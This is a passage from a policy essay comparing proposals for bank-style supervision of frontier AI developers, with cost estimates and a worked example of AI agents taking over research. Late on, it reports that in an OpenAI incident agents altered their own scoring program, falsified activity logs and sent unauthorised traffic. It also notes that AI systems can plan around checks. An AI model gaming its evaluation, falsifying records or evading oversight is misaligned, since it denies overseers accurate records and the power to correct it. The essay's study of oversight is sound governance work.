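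Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself, has suggested a different safeguard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and can tell if an evaluator is too friendly or incompetent. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had come fairly close to this, although METR had not published its code or prompts.

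METR's November assessment falls well short of that standard, through no fault of METR's. Readers learned what METR had concluded and that most of its best evidence was missing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes between access and evidence. Six METR employees with company laptops may learn a great deal, but outsiders benefit only from what they can check or have good reason to trust. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

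Cotra also doubts that evaluators can verify much yet. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure the risk. She would rather evaluators investigated open questions as scientists do. A bank examiner can check a bank's cash against an agreed rule, whereas METR often has to work out what to measure first. A company can hardly be sure what its evaluators would want to know while they are still working that out themselves.

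### Compared with a bank supervisor

Evaluators can already set some expectations. In May METR recommended that Anthropic survey more staff, offer more detailed answers and report other evidence that might give earlier warning. A supervisor's letter to a bank contains similar requests. But the PRA can demand a response by a deadline and check it, while Anthropic can ignore METR's recommendations if it is willing to be criticised.

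The arrangement at Anthropic is probably the best channel any frontier developer has with outsiders. The evaluators know the subject and work in the same building as the people who have concerns. Amodei wanted evaluators to report incidents, but an evaluator who hears about Carrow's missing records may have nobody in government to tell, and may not be free to do so even if there is someone.

This limits how much evaluators can strengthen a legal duty. In the earlier example, Carrow saw a 0.1 chance that the matter was notifiable and a 0.3 chance of discovery. With an EU fine of $100 million, the expected cost of silence was 0.1 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $3 million, against $5 million for telling the Commission. If embedded evaluators doubled the chance of discovery to 0.6, the expected cost of silence would rise to $6 million and Carrow would tell. But if confidentiality rules kept the evaluators'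 discoveries from the Commission, Carrow could stay quiet at no extra risk of a fine.

Rewards for candour are weaker still. METR can't offer lighter oversight in return, and its next report may include anything awkward the company tells it. Repeated dealings give a bank a reason to stay on good terms with a supervisor it can't get rid of, but they also put pressure on an evaluator, which has to stay on good enough terms with the company to keep working inside it.

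A private evaluator lacks most of the powers that make a bank supervisor hard to ignore. It has no legal right to documents or interviews and cannot order a company to fix anything. Lying to a US bank examiner is a federal crime, but misleading METR seems to carry no comparable penalty. Redaction also limits an evaluator more than confidentiality limits a supervisor, because the PRA can act on a bank's secrets without revealing them, while METR acts mainly by publishing.

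The evaluators have one advantage over bank supervisors, who usually keep what they know confidential. The public learned the details of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open supervisory findings only after the bank had failed. METR, by contrast, told the public about the gap between Anthropic's two risk reports within three months, while Anthropic could still address it.

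## Proposals for a supervisor of frontier AI developers

METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it cannot make the company hand over documents or fix problems. Several writers and organisations, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, want a supervisor with those powers. They disagree about whether the supervisor should be a government agency, an industry body or private evaluators backed by the government. None of their proposals appears to include an open-ended duty to inform the supervisor.

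### Six designs

Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would send officials regular reports on their work, safety measures and test results, and officials could ask for more information. At first, officials might mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a model, require changes to it or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

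Bennett builds on this proposal but says more about how closely officials should watch each company. A team assigned to one developer would begin by checking how the developer manages risk. The team would investigate in more detail when something seemed wrong, for example by repeating a test that had given a surprising result. Bennett doubts that the team would need permanent desks at the company, since UK bank supervisors mostly manage without them.

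ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a US federal law. Government examiners would test models, including those a developer uses only internally. They would check that the developer follows its published safety framework and that the framework meets federal standards. A standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's would examine the developer's safety practices. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless they had asked a court to extend it.

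The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of a government agency. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar body for AI developers. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and its staff would audit each developer's work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board by two or three. Google has backed a version of the idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another.

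Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, would instead build on evaluators such as METR. A few of them would always be inside each company, reading its Slack messages and logs and asking to speak to executives. They could call someone in government with the power to intervene. The White House would tell the companies that it wanted this, and Congress could legislate later. Leicht prefers private evaluators because the US government lacks the expertise and its agencies are still fighting over who controls AI policy. Leicht also expects that a safety team's Slack channel would go quiet if officials joined it.

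*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), summarised in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks of a model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test it and could block a training run. Outside evaluators modelled on bank supervisors would work inside each company. The law would limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself, and would stop models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

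| | Legal basis | Who supervises | Strongest power | What developers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Ban on unsupervised frontier training | Government agency | Revoking a licence | Regular reports, and answers to questions |
| Bennett | Legal right to information | A government team for each company | Blocking or undoing a release | Frequent data, and answers to questions |
| ARI | Federal law that lapses after nine years | Government examiners, perhaps later with private verifiers | Halting development, subject to a court | Safety incidents, and figures on automated research |
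| Thomas | Federal law with compulsory membership | Industry-funded body under a government agency | Suspending a released model | What the body's rules and auditors require |
| Leicht | White House pressure, then law | Private evaluators | None of the evaluators' own | What evaluators or officials ask for |
| Amodei | Federal, state or foreign law | Agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Blocking a training run | Risk assessments and serious incidents |

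Thomas would fund the supervisor by charging the companies that supply computing power, rather than by levying fees on developers as bank supervisors do on banks. The suppliers would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could put pressure on the budget. ARI wants dedicated government funding for examiners. If private verifiers joined the examiners, developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator.

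ARI's proposal comes closest to a duty to volunteer information. Besides reporting safety incidents, a developer would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its own research. Deciding what counts as "material" takes some judgement, but the rule covers only research automation. Thomas would give each company licensed safety officers with a direct line to the body's board. This would help the officers report concerns but would not oblige them to.

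Most of these designs seem to assume that people with enough access will find things out themselves. US banking supervision works on the same assumption, but JPMorgan's resident examiners missed what the bank had left out of its reports. A legislature could add the wording of Principle 11 to any of the proposed laws in a sentence or two. That wording would be most useful alongside Wills's, Bennett's or ARI's design, because each would provide officials for a developer to inform.

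### How many people and how much money

According to Bennett, the Federal Reserve's dedicated teams at its largest banks have 15 to 20 people each. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says there are roughly five frontier developers, few enough that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry of assessors. A team of the Federal Reserve's size for each of five developers would require 75 to 100 people in total.

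The number of companies to be supervised matters more than the size of the team. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten US firms, and supervising ten would take 150 to 200 people. The paper argues that a law should cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, rather than models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This would avoid the EU's problem that models far from the frontier pass a fixed threshold. A spending test also suits an open-ended duty, because the duty belongs to a company and continues between models.

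Bank supervision is an imperfect guide to how large a team supervising an AI developer should be. The largest banks have far more staff and lines of business than an AI developer. But the team supervising a developer would have to run difficult tests of its own and supervise something that changes faster.

A rough budget needs some assumptions:

- 60% of the staff are engineers and researchers on $1 million a year, the benchmark Thomas gives for high-quality AI engineers;
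- the other 40% are examiners, lawyers and security staff who cost $250,000 each;
- offices, secure computers and support add half as much again.

For 100 people, salaries come to $60 million for engineers and $10 million for other staff, and the total with overheads is $105 million a year. For 75 people, the total is about $79 million. If engineers also accepted $250,000, the range would fall to $28–38 million. These figures exclude computing power for large tests, which the law could require developers to supply.

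If five developers split the larger budget equally, each would pay $21 million, about 0.2% of the $10 billion annual revenue of Carrow, the invented developer. Recruiting the 45 to 60 engineers should be much harder than raising the money, since METR has only about 35 employees in all roles.

### When AI takes over a developer's research

Suppose that in January, AI agents working without human direction use 30% of Carrow's research computing. Staff check half of the changes the agents make to the code that trains new models. The agents are good at the work, so researchers hand over a little more every week. By the end of June, the agents use 80% of the computing, and staff check 5% of their changes. Nobody has been hurt, Carrow has released nothing new, and no manager decided to let AI take over the research.

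A regulator would have good reason to care about automated research. ARI points out that it can speed up progress in every other area of risk, and that human oversight shrinks as automation grows. Carrow might build a much more capable model before anyone understood the last one.

#### With a list of triggers

California's current list would probably not cover the change, because Carrow has had no critical safety incident. The summaries of internal risks that Carrow sends the state might mention it. ARI's list would do much better because ARI anticipated this event. But the agents' share rises by only about two percentage points a week, so Carrow could argue that no single week brought a material change. The government might not find out until Carrow's quarterly filing showed that the share had reached about 55% by the end of March.

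Lists also depend on definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why. Automated research makes some definitions outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer whose AI discovers a more efficient way to build models. The next model might then need too little computing power to count as a frontier model, even if it is more capable than the last.

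#### With an open-ended duty but no supervisor

By June, Carrow could hardly deny that a regulator would expect to know. It is much less clear when the duty began to apply. In the earlier example, Carrow faced a fine of $100 million, a 0.3 chance of discovery and a $5 million cost of telling the regulator. On those figures, it pays to disclose once Carrow thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the matter is notifiable. Carrow might reach that point in April, while a more cautious company might reach it in February. With New York's fines, disclosure would never pay for either company.

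Carrow would also have to decide what to report. It might say that AI "now assists with most research", while another developer reported the hours its staff had saved and a third estimated how much faster it was working. Even if all three statements were true, an official couldn't tell which company had gone furthest in using AI for research.

#### With the duty and a supervisor's letter

Suppose instead that a supervisor had written to Carrow at the start of January. The letter says that the supervisor is worried about staff losing track of what the agents do, and it asks for three figures every month:

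- the share of research computing that agents use without a person's direction;
- the share of the agents' changes to training code that staff check before the changes take effect;
- how long Carrow takes to build a model, and how long independent reviewers take to check it.

The first two are close to measures that ARI wants the law to require. The third comes from *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who can stop a frontier developer. An official could also borrow from *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which suggests disclosing, among other things, how well AI can do specific research tasks and what incidents have resulted from automating them.

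The letter also tells Carrow to telephone within two days if the agents' share of computing passes 50%. At a steady pace, that happens in mid-March. The supervisor visits, and Carrow agrees to check the agents' most important changes before it starts another large training run.

So far the letter has worked only as a private list of triggers, like the instruction to Ashdown, the invented bank. The duty becomes useful in May, when an engineer notices that most of Carrow's checks take less than ten seconds. Carrow is now checking 40% of changes, an apparent improvement, and its figures are accurate. The letter doesn't specify how long a check should take, but the supervisor explained its concern there, so Carrow can tell that the supervisor would want to know about the short checks.

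A very good list might catch even this, since ARI's filings would cover whether staff have enough time to assess what the AI produces. But someone had to think of that before writing the rule, whereas a supervisor who learns of a new problem can raise it in the letter to every developer the following week.

A company can also answer a supervisor's letter with a misleading figure. Carrow could raise the share of changes it checks by telling its agents to bundle many small changes into one. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game such figures as soon as they matter, and want the supervisor to keep the raw records. The general duty gives the supervisor some protection, because Carrow would be hiding something it knew the supervisor cared about.

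### An order for introducing the parts

In the US, a new regulator would face a political obstacle before any practical one. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill would still have to survive a veto by an administration that prefers light regulation. It makes sense to begin with what needs no legislation:

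1. An existing body, such as the UK's AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), names one official for each developer and publishes examples of what it would like to hear.
2. The legislature passes a list of triggers, a few regular figures and an open-ended duty. The same law gives officials the right to documents and interviews, and a narrow emergency power to stop dangerous work.
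3. The regulator hires a team for each developer, starting with those that have automated most of their research, and each team sends its first letter.
4. Once the letters have been in force for a year or so, the regulator starts to impose large fines for silence on doubtful matters, and the legislature considers wider powers to delay a model.

The duty would start before most of the supervisors are in place because, even without them, it would help in cases as obvious as the attack on Hugging Face. Until the letters go out, however, the regulator should punish companies only for failing to report matters that obvious. Otherwise a cautious company would probably report everything, which would be more than a new office with few staff could handle.

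The first law should include a protection from ARI. No developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, or for filing errors that it found and corrected itself in good faith. This would make disclosure less risky, though Carrow would still worry that a disclosure might delay its launch.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a warning has little force if the company knows an order will never follow, which is a reason to give the supervisor strong powers sooner. But a power to stop any training run could discourage disclosure, as California's proposed shutdown power might. The emergency power in the second step is meant as a compromise that makes a warning credible without threatening every launch.

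Leicht's route is quicker, because it starts with private evaluators who already know the companies and needs only a phone call from the White House. It could fill the gap before the second step. But a later administration could drop it just as easily, and developers would learn to please whoever was in office.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Rosenbacke and colleagues think bank supervision works because a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, and because the supervisor can move step by step from questions to orders and ultimately has the power to act. They would let an embedded team stop a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, and would begin with a contract between the developers and an independent body. Banking offers a precedent, since the New York clearing house examined its member banks before the US had a central bank,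 and suspended or expelled those that failed.

They admit that a contract is least binding when it is most needed, because a developer facing a stop on years of work could withdraw or move the work to a country the contract did not cover. They also list four ways in which frontier AI differs from the older industries they draw on: its speed, its spread across borders, the irreversibility of some mistakes, and the ability of an AI system to understand a check and plan around it.

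Bank supervisors already deal with cross-border problems by sharing information and agreeing international standards. Irreversible actions are a harder problem. A bank can correct a misreported dollar figure, and can sometimes borrow more dollars if it runs out, but a developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Disclosure after the event is therefore less useful than it is in banking, and a supervisor should ask in its letter about plans as well as results.

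The last difference is that a developer's own AI agents may falsify its records, a problem banks don't have. During the OpenAI incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. A developer could therefore pass a false record to its supervisor in good faith. An open-ended duty covers only what a company knows, as the US nuclear regulator found with its own residual duty at Davis-Besse. As a partial remedy, a separate system should record what the agents do, so that no agent writes its own log, and the supervisor should check that the agents cannot access that system.

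### Measuring risk and keeping up with it

Cotra points out that nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. This problem affects supervisors as well as evaluators, so it is fair to ask what a supervisor would supervise. Bennett replies that this uncertainty is a reason to prefer a flexible official to a fixed rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that, for now, the main task of regulation may be to reduce the uncertainty by letting the government and the public see what developers are doing.

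That reply supports requiring reports better than it supports intervening. Carrow's supervisor can ask what share of changes staff check without knowing what share would be safe. But it would be hard to persuade a court that checking only 5% was dangerous, and under ARI's plan a court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold an emergency order. The first supervisors will probably be much better at learning about problems than at preventing them.

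Speed is a more serious difficulty. Supervisors could not keep up with Silicon Valley Bank, and AI developers can change faster. Even a developer's own staff can be too slow to recognise a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

A supervisor who is present all year should still be faster than a legislature or an annual inspection. The developer can also slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the delay could grow. Two weeks looks short compared with the two months it took OpenAI to understand what its engineers had seen. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a less arbitrary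 delay, in which a developer would publish in advance the checks it must finish before the next big step, and wait until it had finished them. This gives the supervisor something definite to verify, though a company that wrote its own list could make it very short.

### Staff and secrets

Supervisors need to understand what they read, and people with that expertise can earn far more at a developer. Wills thinks the government can attract some of them by offering public service and real decisions to make. Thomas is more doubtful, and a main reason Thomas gives for an industry-funded body is that Congress does not, in practice, let civil servants earn $1 million. The UK's AISI has hired well, but it does not have to supervise anyone. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

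A regulator's legal powers may have little effect if it cannot hire enough people. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's staff. An open-ended duty has the same weakness, because Carrow could comply by telephoning an official who didn't understand the problem.

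Any supervisor would be a target for thieves, because its officials would hold secrets from several developers at once. Wills lists this among the drawbacks of supervision. Bennett would have officials examine a model's weights at the company instead of taking a copy. ARI's proposal would keep filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests.

These precautions protect the weights better than they protect everything else. A monthly account of how far Carrow had automated its research would interest a competitor or a foreign government even if it contained no code. The supervisor could read the details at Carrow and write down only its conclusions. But thin records cause problems too, as the FSA's auditors found with Northern Rock, so a secure archive seems worth paying for.

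### Arbitrary officials and dependent ones

Officials who can choose what to ask for and whom to punish may choose badly, or for political reasons. An open-ended duty increases this risk because an official might decide after the event that a company should have disclosed something. An AI law could copy two protections that firms have under Principle 11, which covers only what the regulator would reasonably expect to be told and requires the regulator to prove fault. The law could also limit supervisors' letters to a few serious risks named in the statute.

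Developers in the US are already subject to a good deal of government discretion. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model after release by imposing export controls, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and the restrictions ended through informal negotiations. Amodei wants a defined process for blocking a model, to avoid what Parekh's summary calls "arbitrary, secretive calls". A supervisor that wrote down what it expected would be more predictable for developers than the current approach.

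The proposals restrain officials in different ways. ARI relies on courts and the nine-year limit. Because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas relies on the industry body's board, whose members would serve for more than four years and could not be removed by the president. Leicht's plan has the weakest restraints, since it relies on telephone calls from the White House. Leicht calls this objectionable but thinks nothing better will be available soon.

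A supervisor may also be too weak, because it would depend on the developer for access and often for help in understanding what it saw. Leicht complains that the private evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days, and expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires companies to admit them. A legal right to documents and interviews would mostly prevent developers from refusing access.

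It would not stop a developer choosing which documents to bring to a supervisor's attention. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that no rule can make a supervisor fully independent, and want every limit on the supervisor's access recorded and published so that exceptions cannot grow unnoticed. An open-ended duty to inform also helps, because a developer that steers the supervisor away from a subject then breaches the duty even if it answers every question truthfully.

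### Whether supervision would protect the incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase probably refers here to a company obtaining rules that hold back its competitors. Sacks has also said that fears about AI are "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

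People who want regulation share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic would benefit from a pause because, as Karpf noted, it was winning the race it proposed to slow.

The charge is strongest against the FINRA-style body, because its members would help to write the rules. Thomas would let the government agency decide who has to be a member, recognising that established companies would want to draw that boundary to suit themselves. The charge is weaker against Amodei's views on other laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect AI companies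 from liability. A company that wanted comfortable rules would normally ask for the opposite.

Charging companies for a supervisor's costs could still favour large ones. A flat fee of $21 million would be trivial for Carrow but would take 4% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million. A fee in proportion to revenue would fix that. ARI would cover only companies that had trained a frontier model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, which would exclude the smallest.

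Compliance also takes staff time, which a levy can't adjust. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest lighter rules for less capable developers and shared services for supervising them, but concede that these would narrow the gap, not close it. An open-ended duty on its own could widen it, because a small company has fewer lawyers to work out what a vague rule requires. Being able to phone an official and ask what the rule requires would help such a company.
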